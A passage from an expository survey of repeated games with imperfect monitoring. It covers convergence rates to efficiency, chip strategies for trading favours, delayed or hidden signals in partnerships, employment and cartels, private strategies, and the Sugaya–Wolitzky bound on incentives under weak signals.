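### How closely players can approach

Hörner and Takahashi's Proposition 7 gives the matching upper bound on the loss, under assumptions close to those of the 1994 folk theorem. The feasible set must again have as many dimensions as there are players, but pairwise full rank must hold at every unrandomized combination of actions, not only at the efficient ones. For each player, some combination of actions that holds that player to the minmax payoff must also have individual full rank for everyone else.

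For any closed set of feasible payoffs in which every player gets strictly more than their minmax payoff and strictly less than their highest possible stage-game payoff, there is a constant K such that, at every δ below 1, each payoff in the set is within K(1 − δ)^(1/2) of some perfect public equilibrium payoff.

The proof uses Fudenberg and Levine's maximal scores, with a limit on the size of the transfers. One fixed limit is enough for all directions because the targets stay away from the minmax and from each player's maximum. The transfers then span a distance of order 1 − δ on the payoff graph. In the shrunken and rounded set with radius r, the available room is of order r(1 − δ)^(1/2), so the transfers fit if r is a large enough multiple of (1 − δ)^(1/2). The loss is also of order (1 − δ)^(1/2).

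The payoff (2, 2) meets the conditions, since 2 lies between the minmax payoff of 0 and the maximum of 3. Together, the two propositions imply that the rate is exactly (1 − δ)^(1/2) whenever the signals have full support and satisfy the rank conditions. Convergence can be slower near targets that give a player only the minmax payoff.

To see the reason for the restriction on maximum payoffs, suppose that the target gives player 1 their highest possible payoff in the game. With player 1's payoff on the horizontal axis, the boundary near this target is almost vertical, so moving along it changes player 2's payoff a lot but player 1's very little. A transfer large enough to motivate player 1 would therefore require a very long step along the boundary.

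The players can avoid this problem by choosing the actions that give player 1 the maximum, since player 1 is then playing a best reply. But player 2 may still need incentives. Because the boundary is not perfectly vertical, every change in player 2's continuation payoff also changes player 1's slightly. If another action would give player 1 the same payoff today, even a slight change can make player 1 switch to it.

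Proposition 8 excludes such ties by also assuming that, whenever a combination of actions gives a player their highest possible payoff, each of that player's other actions would give strictly less. All games satisfy this except those with exact coincidences between payoffs. The square-root rate then holds for every closed set of targets above the minmax, including those at which a player gets the maximum. The prisoner's dilemma does not need this extension, because a player can get 3 only when the other gets −1, which is below the minmax payoff.

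### What the unknown constant hides

Hörner and Takahashi give a figure of 14 percent for the prisoner's dilemma at δ = 0.98, but this is only the square root of 1 − δ. The actual loss lies between κ × 0.14 and K × 0.14.

Converting the 14 percent into a loss therefore requires working out the constant for a particular game; the figure is not itself a share of the efficient payoff. If the players measured the same payoffs in cents instead of dollars, both constants would be 100 times larger, but the square root would still be 0.14.

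The amount of noise also affects only the constants. The exponent is 1/2 whether signals are wrong once in a thousand periods or almost half the time. In the circle calculation above, the loss per partner is about 0.81 times the square root of (1 − δ)/δ. With the nearly useless signals of the previous section, which require transfers 30 times as large, 0.81 becomes about 24. At δ = 0.98, the formula then gives a loss of about 3.5 per partner. This is more than the 2 that cooperation is worth, so the calculation doesn't show what these partners can achieve at that level of patience.

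Noise sets the speed only in the sense that full-support noise changes the exponent. The precision of the signals affects only the constant, though for a given discount factor the constant can easily matter more than the exponent. Sugaya and Wolitzky's 2022 paper makes part of the dependence on precision explicit. Its lower bound on the loss replaces 1 − δ with the ratio of 1 − δ to a measure of signal precision, and the exponent can be arbitrarily close to 1/2 but must exceed it.

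Even comparisons between two levels of patience are only approximate, because the propositions place the loss between two multiples of the square root that may be far apart. With the signal probabilities of the partnership with separate results, the proof of Proposition 4 gives a κ of roughly 0.02. The corresponding distance from (2, 2) in the circle calculation is more than 50 times as large. A sharper proof would narrow this gap, but an applied economist cannot tell from the published bounds whether the loss at δ = 0.98 is negligible or severe.

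Hörner and Takahashi accept that a rate is an imperfect measure but defend it as the next best thing to an exact description of equilibrium payoffs at a fixed δ. They give bounds for noisy signals only for perfect public equilibria, and leave open whether payoffs could converge faster under strategies that use private information.

### Counting favours

The upper bounds establish that good equilibria exist, but these equilibria use complicated strategies. Players have to track a point inside a rounded set and find suitable transfers in every period. Kawahara shows that, in one natural game, a simple rule for counting favours achieves the same square-root rate.

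In each period of this game, player 1 receives a good with probability p, player 2 receives one with the same probability, and otherwise neither does. Only the recipient knows that the good has arrived. The recipient can consume it, for a payoff of 1, or give it to the other player, to whom it is worth γ > 1. If both players always give, each gets the efficient average payoff of pγ. Both players see any gift. When there is no gift, a player who received nothing cannot tell whether the other kept a good or also received nothing.

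Under a *chip strategy*, which the economist Markus Möbius introduced in 2001, each player starts with n imaginary chips. A player who receives a good gives it away and gets one of the other player's chips in return. Once a player holds all 2n chips, the other has none left to give, so the first player keeps any good that arrives until the other gives away a good and gets a chip back. The players lose efficiency only in these periods.

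More chips make such periods rarer, but they also weaken incentives. A player who holds all the chips but one and has just received a good can keep it, which is worth 1 now, or give it away to earn the last chip. That chip is valuable because it delays the day the player runs out. With many chips that day is far off, so a player who discounts the future will prefer to keep the good. The discount factor therefore limits the number of chips players can use.

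Kawahara solves for the value of each number of chips and finds that the largest workable number grows in proportion to (1 − δ)^(−1/2). A player's holdings go up and down at random, typically moving by an amount proportional to the square root of T over T periods. Players with discount factor δ care mainly about roughly the next 1/(1 − δ) periods, during which their holdings move by about (1 − δ)^(−1/2) chips. If they used many more chips than that, running out would hardly matter to them. The share of periods spent at the limits is roughly inversely proportional to the number of chips, so the loss is of order (1 − δ)^(1/2).

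In this case the constant is known. As δ approaches 1, the loss per player under the best chip strategy approaches

√(p(γ − 1)(1 − δ)/2).

Suppose that each player receives a good a quarter of the time and that a gift is worth 2 to the other player. The efficient average payoff is then 0.5, and players who never give get 0.25. At δ = 0.98, Kawahara's exact formulas allow four chips in total and give each player about 0.454. At δ = 0.9998, they allow 46 chips and give about 0.495. The players' impatience, 1 − δ, falls by a factor of 100, while their loss relative to the efficient payoff falls by a factor of about 10.

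No perfect public equilibrium of this game can improve on the exponent. Kawahara's version of the lower bound applies because all three public outcomes (a gift by player 1, a gift by player 2 and no gift) are possible when both players intend to give. Proposition 4 itself covers only the prisoner's dilemma, and it would not apply here even without that restriction, because a gift by player 1 is impossible if player 1 intends to keep the good.

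Other strategies can still do better at a fixed δ. Atila Abdulkadiroğlu and Kyle Bagwell studied equilibria in which an owed favour may shrink over time. For some values of p and γ, these equilibria give both players more than the best chip strategy does. Such refinements can lower the constant but cannot change the exponent.

The simple rule also depends on symmetry. If one player receives goods more often than the other, chips accumulate on one side, and the loss does not vanish however patient the players are. The players can correct this by using a public coin toss to decide whether a gift earns a chip. Kawahara (last revised 2020) reports that, with this correction, the loss again shrinks at least as fast as the square root of 1 − δ.

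## The view that hiding or delaying signals restores efficiency

Two partners who see only one joint result after each period lose about 0.67 each compared with full cooperation, no matter how patient they are. Pearce and colleagues found that the partners can do much better if they see the same noisy results later. In their model, a lower interest rate always makes more cooperation possible, but once the rate is low, shorter periods and quicker reporting make less possible. Later work reached similar conclusions about employers who keep their evaluations to themselves and cartels that communicate through a mediator. In each case, only the timing or visibility of the signals changes.

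### Releasing the results in blocks

Suppose again that the joint result is bad with probability 0.2 if both partners cooperate and 0.5 if one defects. The partners now divide time into blocks of T periods and learn all T results at the end of each block. If at least one result was good, they start a new block and ignore past results. If all T were bad, they toss a public coin to decide whether to stop cooperating permanently. Let L be the expected fall in each partner's continuation payoff after a block with only bad results.

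When both cooperate, all T results are bad with probability 0.2^T. One defection raises this to 0.5 × 0.2^(T−1), an increase of 0.3 × 0.2^(T−1). Ignoring discounting within the block, the partners can deter a single defection if

0.3 × 0.2^(T−1) × L ≥ 1 − δ.

Bad luck alone triggers the punishment with probability 0.2^T, so each partner loses 0.2^T × L per block on average. With the smallest L that deters defection, this loss is (1 − δ) × 0.2/0.3. These partners lose that amount once every T periods, rather than every period as partners who see every result do, so their average loss is 0.67/T.

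The efficiency loss falls because one threat deters defection in all T periods. A partner in the middle of a block doesn't know whether an earlier result was good, so the threat still deters defection. A single defection also multiplies the probability of punishment by 2.5, whatever the length of the block.

| Periods per block | Loss per partner | Largest workable 1 − δ | Probability that all results are bad when both cooperate |
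|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.0009 | 0.0003 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.0000003 | 0.0000001 |

The third column follows because L cannot exceed the value of the partnership, 2 − 0.67/T. For T = 3, the condition becomes 0.012 × L ≥ 1 − δ with L at most 1.78, so 1 − δ can be at most about 0.02. Partners with δ = 0.98 can just sustain blocks of this length, which raise their average payoff from 1.33 to about 1.77. For T = 10, 1 − δ can be at most about 3 in 10 million.

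Each period added to T divides the workable 1 − δ by about five. To halve their loss, the partners must double T, which requires roughly squaring 1 − δ. The rule therefore approaches full efficiency, but far more slowly than the square-root rate that Hörner and Takahashi proved for games with transfers.

A partner might also defect several times before the results come out. With k defections the gain is at most k times as large, but the probability that all results are bad rises by a factor of 2.5^k. The expected punishment, as a multiple of the gain from one defection, is (2.5^k − 1)/1.5, which is 1 for one defection, 3.5 for two and 9.75 for three. If one defection is not worthwhile, several are even less attractive.

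This depends on keeping the results secret until the block ends. If the partners saw each result immediately, the first good one would end the threat for the rest of the block, and both would defect until the next block began. If both cooperate in the first period, this would happen right after it with probability 0.8.

### Keeping score over a long review

Punishing only when every result is bad wastes information, since nine bad results out of ten have the same consequence as none. A *review strategy* instead counts the bad results over many periods and punishes if the total passes a threshold. Ariel Rubinstein introduced the idea in 1979, and in 1985 Roy Radner developed it for discounted principal-agent games.

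For example, the partners might review 100 results at a time and punish if more than 30 are bad. They expect 20 bad results if both cooperate and 50 if one always defects. Two cooperating partners fail about 0.6 percent of their reviews, while a partner who always defects passes only about one review in 25,000. A single defection is harder to deter because it raises the probability of failing by only about 0.14 percentage points. At δ = 0.998, the threat of ending cooperation is still enough to deter it, and the loss is about 0.05 per partner. The all-bad rule allows blocks of at most four periods at that δ, with a loss of about 0.17.

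The review works only if the partners do not know the running score. Suppose they have seen ten bad results after 80 periods. Even 20 more would bring the total only to 30, which still passes, so neither has any reason to cooperate in the remaining periods. The same is true once they have seen 31 bad results, because they will fail whatever they do.

A review whose score both partners can follow is a public strategy, so it cannot exceed the limit of 1.33 each, whatever its length or threshold. Doing better requires keeping the score secret or using other private information.

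The agent in Radner's model can know the score without reducing efficiency as much. Only the agent can shirk, so a penalty can transfer payoff to the principal instead of destroying it. In addition, the agent can exploit only the gap between the expected total and the threshold. That gap needs to grow only slightly faster than the square root of the review's length, so it becomes a negligible share of a long review.

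### Employers and cartels that withhold feedback

In 1987, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied an agent who works for T periods but is paid, and consumes, only at the end. Sugaya and Wolitzky use this model to show how valuable it can be to withhold feedback from the agent. If the agent receives no feedback, the principal can impose a harsh penalty when the number of good results falls below a threshold. As T grows, the principal's profit approaches what it would be if the principal could observe effort directly.

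If the agent sees each result as it comes, the threshold stops working, because an agent who is comfortably ahead can relax. The best contract then pays a fixed amount for each good result, so that the incentive is the same whatever the score. But this exposes a risk-averse agent to chance in every period, and the principal has to compensate the agent for that risk. Profit stays below the ideal by a margin that does not vanish however large T becomes. More recently, Mira Frick, Ryota Iijima and Yuhta Ishii studied a single contract based on many signals and found that profit approaches the ideal much faster under a review than under linear pay.

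William Fuchs (2007) studied a continuing employment relationship in which only the employer sees how well the worker has done. Bhaskar, Olszewski and Wiseman (2022) explain in *Robust relational contracts with subjective performance evaluation* that an employer who promised a bonus for good work could save money by claiming that the work was bad. The employer is willing to report honestly only if it loses as much by withholding the bonus as by paying it. The two sides can arrange this by ending a profitable relationship with some probability whenever the employer withholds the bonus.

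Suppose effort costs the worker c, and output is good with probability 0.8 after effort and 0.5 after shirking. The two sides then destroy 0.67c per period on average. The calculation is the same as for the partnership's loss, except that the cost of effort replaces the gain from defecting.

Fuchs reduced this loss in the same way as Pearce and his co-authors. The employer evaluates the worker once every T periods and withholds the bonus only if output was bad in all of them, so the loss falls to 0.67c/T. He also showed that, for any fixed discount factor, one of the best contracts pays a steady wage with no bonuses, and the worker learns the employer's opinion only on being fired.

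David Rahman (2014) applied secrecy to a model of collusion by Yuliy Sannikov and Andrzej Skrzypacz (2007), in which firms agree to restrict output but see only a noisy market price. Overproduction by any firm lowers the price in the same way, so the firms cannot tell from the price who cheated. If they can adjust output very often, each new price movement contains so little information that they cannot sustain collusion at all. Rahman added a mediator who confidentially tells each firm how much to produce. Sugaya and Wolitzky report that withholding feedback from the firms restores efficiency in this model, where efficiency means high joint profits for the cartel at its customers' expense.

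Sugaya and Wolitzky point out that in each of these results, players who use public information cannot provide incentives by transferring future payoff. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, the agent consumes only once. In the partnership and the cartel, players cannot tell from the signals who deviated. Fuchs considers a class of equilibria that leaves no room for such transfers. Players therefore do unusually badly with public information in all these cases. Where transfers are possible, hiding signals cannot improve the exponent in the rate of convergence.

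Secrecy may still help less patient players substantially. In earlier work, Sugaya and Wolitzky found that it has large benefits in some games when δ is not close to 1, including one in which firms collude across several markets.

### Using the memory of one's own actions

Players can also gain from private information when everyone sees every signal at once, because each privately knows their own actions. In *Efficiency in Repeated Games Revisited*, Kandori and Obara (2006) construct equilibria in which players randomize between cooperating and defecting, then react to a public signal differently depending on which they chose. These strategies can make better use of the signal than any public strategy.

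A variant of the partnership shows how. Suppose that the project usually succeeds as long as one partner works:

| | Probability of a bad result |
|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.2 |
| One defects | 0.3 |
| Both defect | 0.9 |

When player 1 cooperates, player 2's defection is hard to detect because it makes a bad result only 1.5 times as likely. When player 1 defects, player 2's defection makes a bad result three times as likely, so player 1 learns more about player 2 by occasionally defecting.

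Under public strategies, punishing both partners after bad results would lower each one's payoff by 0.2/0.1 = 2, the full value of cooperation. Fudenberg and Levine's method shows that no perfect public equilibrium gives the partners more than 2 in total, or 1 each on average, even if they randomize.

Kandori and Obara's equilibrium strategy for the prisoner's dilemma has two states. In this variant, a strategy of that kind works as follows at δ = 0.98:

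- In the *friendly* state, a player cooperates about 97.3 percent of the time and defects about 2.7 percent of the time. The player becomes hostile only after defecting and then seeing a bad result.
- In the *hostile* state, a player always defects. After each good result, the player becomes friendly again with probability of about 2.7 percent.

Both players start in the friendly state, and neither sees the other's state. To check that this is an equilibrium, let F be a player's expected average payoff when the other player is friendly and H the payoff when the other is hostile. Let ε be the probability that a friendly player defects.

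Against a friendly partner, cooperating yields 2 − 3ε today and makes the partner hostile with probability 0.3ε. Defecting yields 1 more today and raises that probability to 0.9ε. A player is indifferent between the two if

δ × 0.6ε × (F − H) = 1 − δ.

A player who cooperates therefore loses 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 on average to the partner's mistaken hostility, so F = 2 − 3ε − 0.5. Against a hostile partner, cooperating lowers today's payoff by 1 but makes a good result more likely, and therefore forgiveness too. The probability of forgiveness again makes the player indifferent, so H = 0.1/0.6 ≈ 0.17. Substituting both values into the condition gives ε ≈ 0.027 and F ≈ 1.42.

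Each player thus expects 1.42, compared with an average of at most 1 under public strategies. As δ approaches 1, the players need to defect less and less often in the friendly state, and the payoff rises towards 1.5. It stays below 2 because even the sharper test sometimes leads a player to punish a partner who cooperated.

The players don't need to work out each other's state from past signals, because both actions are equally good whichever state the partner is in. Kandori and Obara stress this property, which makes the equilibrium much easier to verify than most equilibria in private strategies.

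A public strategy cannot copy the scheme, because it cannot treat bad results that follow a player's own defection differently from other bad results. If the partners had to react to all bad results alike, most of their punishments would follow periods in which both had cooperated and the result was weak evidence of what either had done.

In *Private Strategy and Efficiency*, Obara (2000) had already found a gain of this kind in a version of Radner, Myerson and Maskin's partnership game with a limited choice of efforts. He constructed an equilibrium that improves on the best symmetric public one when there are only two signals. The 2003 version of Kandori and Obara's paper also finds gains in games with many signals, where the folk theorem holds and public strategies do not fail in the limit. In *Less is More* (Kandori and Obara, 2003), payoffs even approach full efficiency as the public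 signal becomes less sensitive to the players' actions.

Private memory also matters in games of fixed length. *Private Strategies in Finitely Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Mailath, Matthews and Sekiguchi, 2001) gives an example in which play in the last period is not an equilibrium of the stage game, even though no later period remains for rewards or punishments. This is possible because players remember different past actions and so have different beliefs about what the others will do.

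The extra information comes from a player's own randomization. *Equivalence of public mixed-strategies and private behavior strategies in games* (2002) compares players who randomize during the game with players who randomize once, before the game, over complete plans. Restricting players to plans that depend only on public signals excludes nothing if they can randomize over those plans. A player who remembers the chosen plan and the public signals can work out all their own past actions, so remembering the plan already gives the player the private memory that Kandori and Obara use.

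### What happens when players are not quite indifferent

Kandori and Obara's players must be indifferent between cooperating and defecting, which requires an exact discount factor. In the example, a friendly player who is slightly more patient than δ = 0.98 strictly prefers to cooperate. That player never defects and so never has reason to become hostile, which lets the partner defect without being punished.

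*Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) examines this weakness in general. In a Blackwell equilibrium, the same strategies must remain an equilibrium at every discount factor close enough to 1. This requirement makes randomized actions hard to sustain. It excludes more as monitoring worsens, because randomization matters more with noisy public signals than with perfect monitoring, and most with private signals.

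Bhaskar and his co-authors found a similar problem in Fuchs's employment contracts. The employer must be indifferent between paying and withholding the bonus, and is supposed to decide based on the worker's performance. Suppose the value of good output to the employer varies slightly from period to period, only the employer sees the variation, and some of it carries over to the next period. An employer who expects a good period will pay the bonus to keep the relationship going, and one who expects a bad period will not. The bonus then depends on the employer's prospects rather than the worker's output, so the worker stops making an effort.

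Bhaskar and colleagues prove that with such shocks, even arbitrarily small ones, no equilibrium has the worker always making an effort. In any equilibrium where the worker does not randomize over effort, the worker never makes one.

In their remedy, the worker occasionally shirks at random. At the end of each period, the worker reports whether they made an effort, and the employer simultaneously reports whether output was good. If the reports don't match, the relationship is more likely to end.

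The worker's random shirking gives the employer a reason to report honestly. Suppose the worker shirks in one period out of ten and the employer's observation is wrong 1 percent of the time. After seeing bad output, the employer is about 92 percent sure that the worker shirked and that the worker will admit it, so reporting bad output is the best way to avoid a disagreement. After seeing good output, the employer is almost certain that the worker worked. Both sides strictly prefer honesty, so small shocks don't change what they report. When the noise is small and the players are patient enough, the worker can work almost all the time and the loss is close to zero.

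With noisier observations, the two sides make announcements only once per block of T periods. In one version, the worker shirks in a single randomly chosen period of each block. In another, the worker shirks in every period of the block or in none, and must be indifferent between the two. The all-bad rule cannot produce this indifference, because its expected punishment rises more than proportionally with the number of periods shirked. A penalty small enough to make constant shirking acceptable would be too small to deter shirking once.

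Some of the resulting contracts therefore set a target that the worker is likely to reach only with consistent effort. This looks more like an ordinary sales target than the all-bad rule does. Under the all-bad rule, with T = 10 and the earlier probabilities, a worker who shirked in all ten periods would still get the bonus 99.9 percent of the time. Both new versions approach full efficiency as the players become arbitrarily patient.

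### Statistical tests that everyone can follow

The tests in *Test-then-Punish* do not depend on hiding anything. Capitaine and colleagues assume that players agree to randomize with certain probabilities, then see each other's actions but not the probabilities actually used. This randomization is the only source of noise, so if players agreed to cooperate every time, a single defection would prove a breach. The model therefore does not cover the noisy results of the partnership above.

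The first version of the strategy tests the record after every period, using a running measure of evidence called an *e-process*. Suppose a player should defect 10 percent of the time, and the others want to detect an increase to 30 percent. They start the measure at 1, multiply it by 3 after each defection and by 7/9 after each cooperation, and punish permanently once it reaches 20. If the player keeps to the agreement, the measure stays at 1 on average, since 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1. Ville's inequality then implies that the probability of ever reaching 20 is at most 1/20, even over an infinite horizon. If the player instead defects 30 percent of the time, the measure reaches 20 after roughly 20 periods.

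This version limits false punishments and detects lasting deviations in finite time on average. But it considers only players who deviate by using the same wrong probabilities in every period. A more flexible player could track the evidence against them, defecting while it was weak and cooperating while it was strong. The first version avoids this running-score problem by assuming that players don't adjust their deviations in this way.

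The second version tests the frequencies of actions in separate batches of periods. It deters arbitrary deviations and also provides incentives after later histories, though its notion of equilibrium allows players to ignore very unlikely histories. But it no longer limits false punishments over the whole game. Both versions can support payoffs close to any feasible combination above the minmax if players are patient enough.

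## The view that patience counts only relative to the precision of monitoring

The folk theorem for noisy public signals and the square-root rate both keep the signal probabilities fixed as δ rises. This is reasonable if players become more patient because interest rates fall, but δ is also close to 1 when players act often. With a yearly interest rate r and periods that last Δ years, δ = e^(−rΔ), so 1 − δ is about rΔ. At a rate of 5 percent, partners who choose their effort once a year have a δ of about 0.95, while partners who choose every day have a δ of about 0.9999. Both pairs care equally about the future, but the daily pair learn far less about each other's effort from one day's results than they would from a year's. A theorem that raises δ while keeping the signal probabilities of a whole year would therefore overstate what the daily pair can achieve.

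### Good news, bad news and shorter periods

In the partnership model of Pearce and colleagues, shorter periods reduce the scope for cooperation when interest rates are low. Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007) explain in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* that the size of this reduction depends on the kind of news that arrives.

Suppose first that the news is bad, with one accident a year on average while both partners cooperate and two if one defects. An accident is then about twice as likely when one partner defects, however short the period is. By the earlier formula for joint punishment, patient partners get about half of the payoff of 2 that full cooperation would give them.

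Now suppose an order is good news: orders arrive twice a year on average while both partners cooperate, and once a year if one defects. The partners then have to punish when no order arrives.

| Length of a period | Probability of no order if both cooperate | Probability of no order if one defects | Loss per partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Six months | 0.37 | 0.61 | 1.54 |
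| Three months | 0.61 | 0.78 | 3.52 |

Cooperation is worth only 2, so partners with three-month periods cannot cooperate, even at an interest rate close to zero. In a short period, there is usually no order whether or not the partners cooperate, so any punishment strong enough to deter defection falls mostly on partners who have cooperated.

### Why a cartel that reacts quickly fails

Some information arrives as a continuous movement rather than as good or bad news. An example is the market price in Sannikov and Skrzypacz's collusion model, to which Rahman added a mediator. Two firms sell an identical product and see only its price, which includes normally distributed noise. They start a price war if the average price in a period falls below a cutoff.

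The noise averages out over time, so firms that act more often have less reliable evidence about each other for each decision. Suppose overproducing for a year would lower the year's average price by one standard deviation. To deter it, the firms need overproduction to raise the probability of a price war by 10 percentage points over a year, or by proportionally less over a shorter period. The table shows how often firms that keep to the agreement would then start a price war by mistake.

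| Firms check the price and adjust output | Probability of a mistaken price war per check | Expected number per year |
|---|---|---|
| Every year | 1.4% | 0.014 |
| Every month | 0.73% | 0.09 |
| Every day | 0.15% | 0.54 |
| Every hour | 0.03% | 2.5 |

In a period of length Δ, overproduction lowers the average price by only √Δ standard deviations, but it must raise the probability of punishment by an amount proportional to Δ. A cutoff that does this leads to mistaken punishment with a probability roughly proportional to √Δ. There are 1/Δ periods in a year, so the yearly number of mistaken punishments grows roughly as 1/√Δ as Δ shrinks. The yearly profit from collusion stays the same, so the losses from these punishments eventually cancel it. Sannikov and Skrzypacz prove that, as Δ approaches 0, the best symmetric equilibrium gives the firms no more than the one-shot equilibrium does.

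Transfers do not help these firms, because overproduction by either one shifts the price in the same way. Any payment that deters one firm from overproducing therefore encourages the other to do so. Suppose the firms take turns producing alone, and a low price extends the current producer's turn. The idle firm then has no reason to sell in secret, since that would lower the price and keep it idle for longer, but the producing firm can prolong its turn by overproducing. Even binding contracts for monetary transfers leave total profits at the one-shot level in the limit.

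The order of the limits matters greatly in this model. With any fixed period length Δ, the firms approach full collusion as r approaches 0. An extremely low price is very strong evidence of overproduction, and patient firms can threaten a punishment so harsh that they need to use it only after such prices. If r is fixed instead, δ also approaches 1 as Δ approaches 0, but the firms cannot collude at all. Profits are highest at some intermediate period length, which gives the firms enough information in each period without giving them too much time to cheat.

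Sannikov and Skrzypacz see the same difficulty in the history of a cartel that produced lysine, an amino acid. Its members first tried to monitor a target price. When the price fell, they blamed one another and could not establish who had overproduced. Their trade association then began collecting each company's output figures every month, and a company that had sold more than its share had to buy lysine from those that had sold less. Replacing a continuous common signal with monthly individual ones allowed the cartel to use transfers instead of price wars.

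### Which signals can support a punishment

Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2010) extend the analysis to general two-player games in *The Role of Information in Repeated Games with Frequent Actions*. Their players see both a continuous signal, which follows a *Brownian motion*, and sudden events, which follow a *Poisson process*, arriving at random but at a certain average rate. By a theorem in probability, any process whose changes are independent and follow the same distribution in every period is a combination of these two.

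When players act often, they can use sudden events both to transfer payoff and to destroy it, but they can use continuous signals only for transfers. The reason is that continuous signals lead to more mistaken punishments. If a deviation has to raise the probability of punishment by an amount of order Δ, where Δ is the length of a period, a test based on a sudden event triggers punishment by mistake with probability of order Δ, while a test based on a continuous signal does so with probability of order √Δ. Mistaken price wars hurt both players, whereas a mistaken transfer takes from one player roughly what it gives the other.

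The same reasoning rules out other elaborate schemes. Two sudden events occur in the same period with probability of order Δ², too rarely to deter a deviation that gains an amount of order Δ. Players also gain almost nothing by judging sudden events and continuous signals jointly, or by using transfers that are not proportional to the continuous signal. These restrictions define a set of payoffs, and players cannot achieve payoffs outside it at any interest rate once periods are short enough. In all but exceptional games, players can achieve every payoff inside this set if r and Δ are both close to 0.

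The results assume that actions change the average movement of the continuous signal but not its volatility. Sannikov and Skrzypacz report that Fudenberg and Levine found that the loss from mistakes drops sharply if a deviation makes the signal more volatile.

### A bound that weighs patience against precision

Frequent actions are only one reason why patience and poor information may go together. In their 2023 paper, Sugaya and Wolitzky therefore let the discount factor and the signals vary freely. Their main theorem states that in every Nash equilibrium, for every player and every way of deviating,

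deviation gain ≤ √( δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance ).

The three quantities are averages over all periods, with period t weighted by (1 − δ)δ^(t−1), as in the players' average payoffs. For each combination of actions, the *occupation measure* is the total weight of the periods in which the players choose it, or its discounted share of periods.

- The *deviation gain* is the average amount by which a player's stage-game payoff would rise if the player followed a different rule, such as defecting whenever the plan calls for cooperation.
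- *Detectability* measures how strongly the deviation changes the signal probabilities. If signal y has probability p(y) under the plan and p′(y) after the deviation, detectability is the sum over all signals of (p(y) − p′(y))²/p(y). Statisticians call this the chi-squared divergence.
- The *payoff variance* is the variance of the player's stage-game payoff across the combinations of actions that the players use over time.

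Detectability is the variance of the ratio (p(y) − p′(y))/p(y), which measures how strongly signal y is evidence for or against a deviation. In the partnership with separate results, a defection raises the probability of a bad result from 0.2 to 0.5, so detectability is 0.3²/0.2 + 0.3²/0.8 = 0.5625. If a defection raises that probability only to 0.21, detectability is 0.000625, 900 times smaller. In the circle example for the 1994 folk theorem, the partners with the weaker signals needed 1 − δ to be about 900 times smaller, because the bound on incentives depends on the ratio of detectability to 1 − δ.

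The theorem covers both public and private signals. It also covers the *blind game*, in which a neutral mediator sees all the signals and privately recommends an action to each player, who sees nothing else. Any outcome that the players can sustain in the original game is also possible in the blind game, so the bound holds however the same signals are distributed among the players. If the mediator has to rely on the players' reports, a deviator can also lie about what they saw. The same bound then holds with a lower measure of detectability, which accounts for the lie that best conceals the deviation. The theorem requires full support, so it does not cover perfect monitoring.

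### How the proof works

The first step considers a single period in which a player could gain g by deviating. To deter this, the player's expected continuation payoff has to fall by at least (1 − δ)g/δ after a deviation. The fall equals the average, over all signals, of (p(y) − p′(y))/p(y) times the distance of the continuation payoff from its mean. By the *Cauchy–Schwarz inequality*, such an average cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations. Writing χ² for detectability, this gives

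variance of the continuation payoff ≥ ((1 − δ)/δ)² × g²/χ².

Weaker signals therefore require larger swings in future payoffs. In the partnership with separate results, χ is 0.75 and g is 1, so the standard deviation of future payoffs must be at least 4/3 in units of the one-period weight. A payment of 10/3 after each bad result has a standard deviation of 10/3 × √(0.2 × 0.8) = 4/3, which equals this minimum.

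The second step follows this variance from period to period. At any date, a player's continuation payoff varies partly because of earlier signals and partly because of the latest one. The *law of total variance* states that the two parts add up, and the first step sets a minimum for the part that the latest signal creates. But a continuation payoff is only an average of later stage-game payoffs. All the variation that the players promise must eventually appear as variation in what they actually receive. Carrying this through all periods gives

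δ × Σ δ^(t−1) Var(u_t) ≥ (1 − δ) × Σ δ^(t−1) g_t²/χ_t²,

where u_t is the player's expected stage-game payoff in period t after each possible history, and g_t and χ_t² are the gain and the detectability in that period.

The last step replaces the values for each period with their averages. The function g²/χ² is convex, so by Jensen's inequality its average is at least its value at the average gain and the average detectability. The left-hand side is at most δ/(1 − δ) times the payoff variance over the whole course of play. Taking square roots gives the theorem.

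### Why the bound grows with the square root of patience

Earlier bounds on incentives grew in proportion to 1/(1 − δ) because they applied to one history at a time. At a single history, the players can make their whole future depend on today's signal. Continuation payoffs can then differ by the full width of the feasible set, while today's gain has a weight of only 1 − δ.

The players cannot do this in every period. Changes in continuation payoffs accumulate like the steps of a random walk. Over the roughly 1/(1 − δ) periods that matter, steps of size s typically add up to s/√(1 − δ). The sum must stay within the feasible payoffs, so s can be at most of order √(1 − δ). Dividing by the weight of today's gain, 1 − δ, gives an incentive of order 1/√(1 − δ). At δ = 0.9999 this is 100, whereas a bound for a single history would allow 10,000.

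The two bounds differ most when signals are weak. Suppose a signal has two equally likely values and a deviation shifts their probabilities by 0.01. Suppose also that the gain and the payoff variance both equal 1, and that payoffs span a range of 2. The bound for a single history then rules out cooperation only until 1/(1 − δ) reaches about 50. Detectability is 0.0004, so Sugaya and Wolitzky's bound rules it out until 1/(1 − δ) reaches about 2,500.

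The bound is also weaker because it limits only the average incentive. Players can still create a very strong incentive in one period if incentives in other periods are weaker. If a plan violates the bound, deviating is profitable in some period, but not necessarily in every period.

### A prisoner's dilemma with weak signals

Sugaya and Wolitzky apply the theorem to a prisoner's dilemma in which joint cooperation gives each player 1 and joint defection gives 0. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator gets −1. Each player's action has its own signal, which is correct with probability π.

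Consider a player who plans to defect whenever they should cooperate. This gains 1 each time, so the average gain is the share of periods in which the player would have cooperated. Detectability is the same share multiplied by (2π − 1)²/(π(1 − π)). After squaring the inequality and cancelling one factor, the theorem implies that

share of periods with cooperation ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × (2π − 1)²/(π(1 − π)) × payoff variance.

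Payoffs vary little if both players cooperate almost all the time. For at least one of the players, the variance is no more than 5/2 times the share of periods without joint cooperation. Near-perfect cooperation thus leaves hardly any variation with which to reward or punish. Combining the two limits, Sugaya and Wolitzky find that the players' average payoff is at most the larger of 1/2 and

1 − (1/5) × ((1 − δ)/δ) × π(1 − π)/(2π − 1)².

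| Discount factor | Signal correct with probability 0.6 | Signal correct with probability 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
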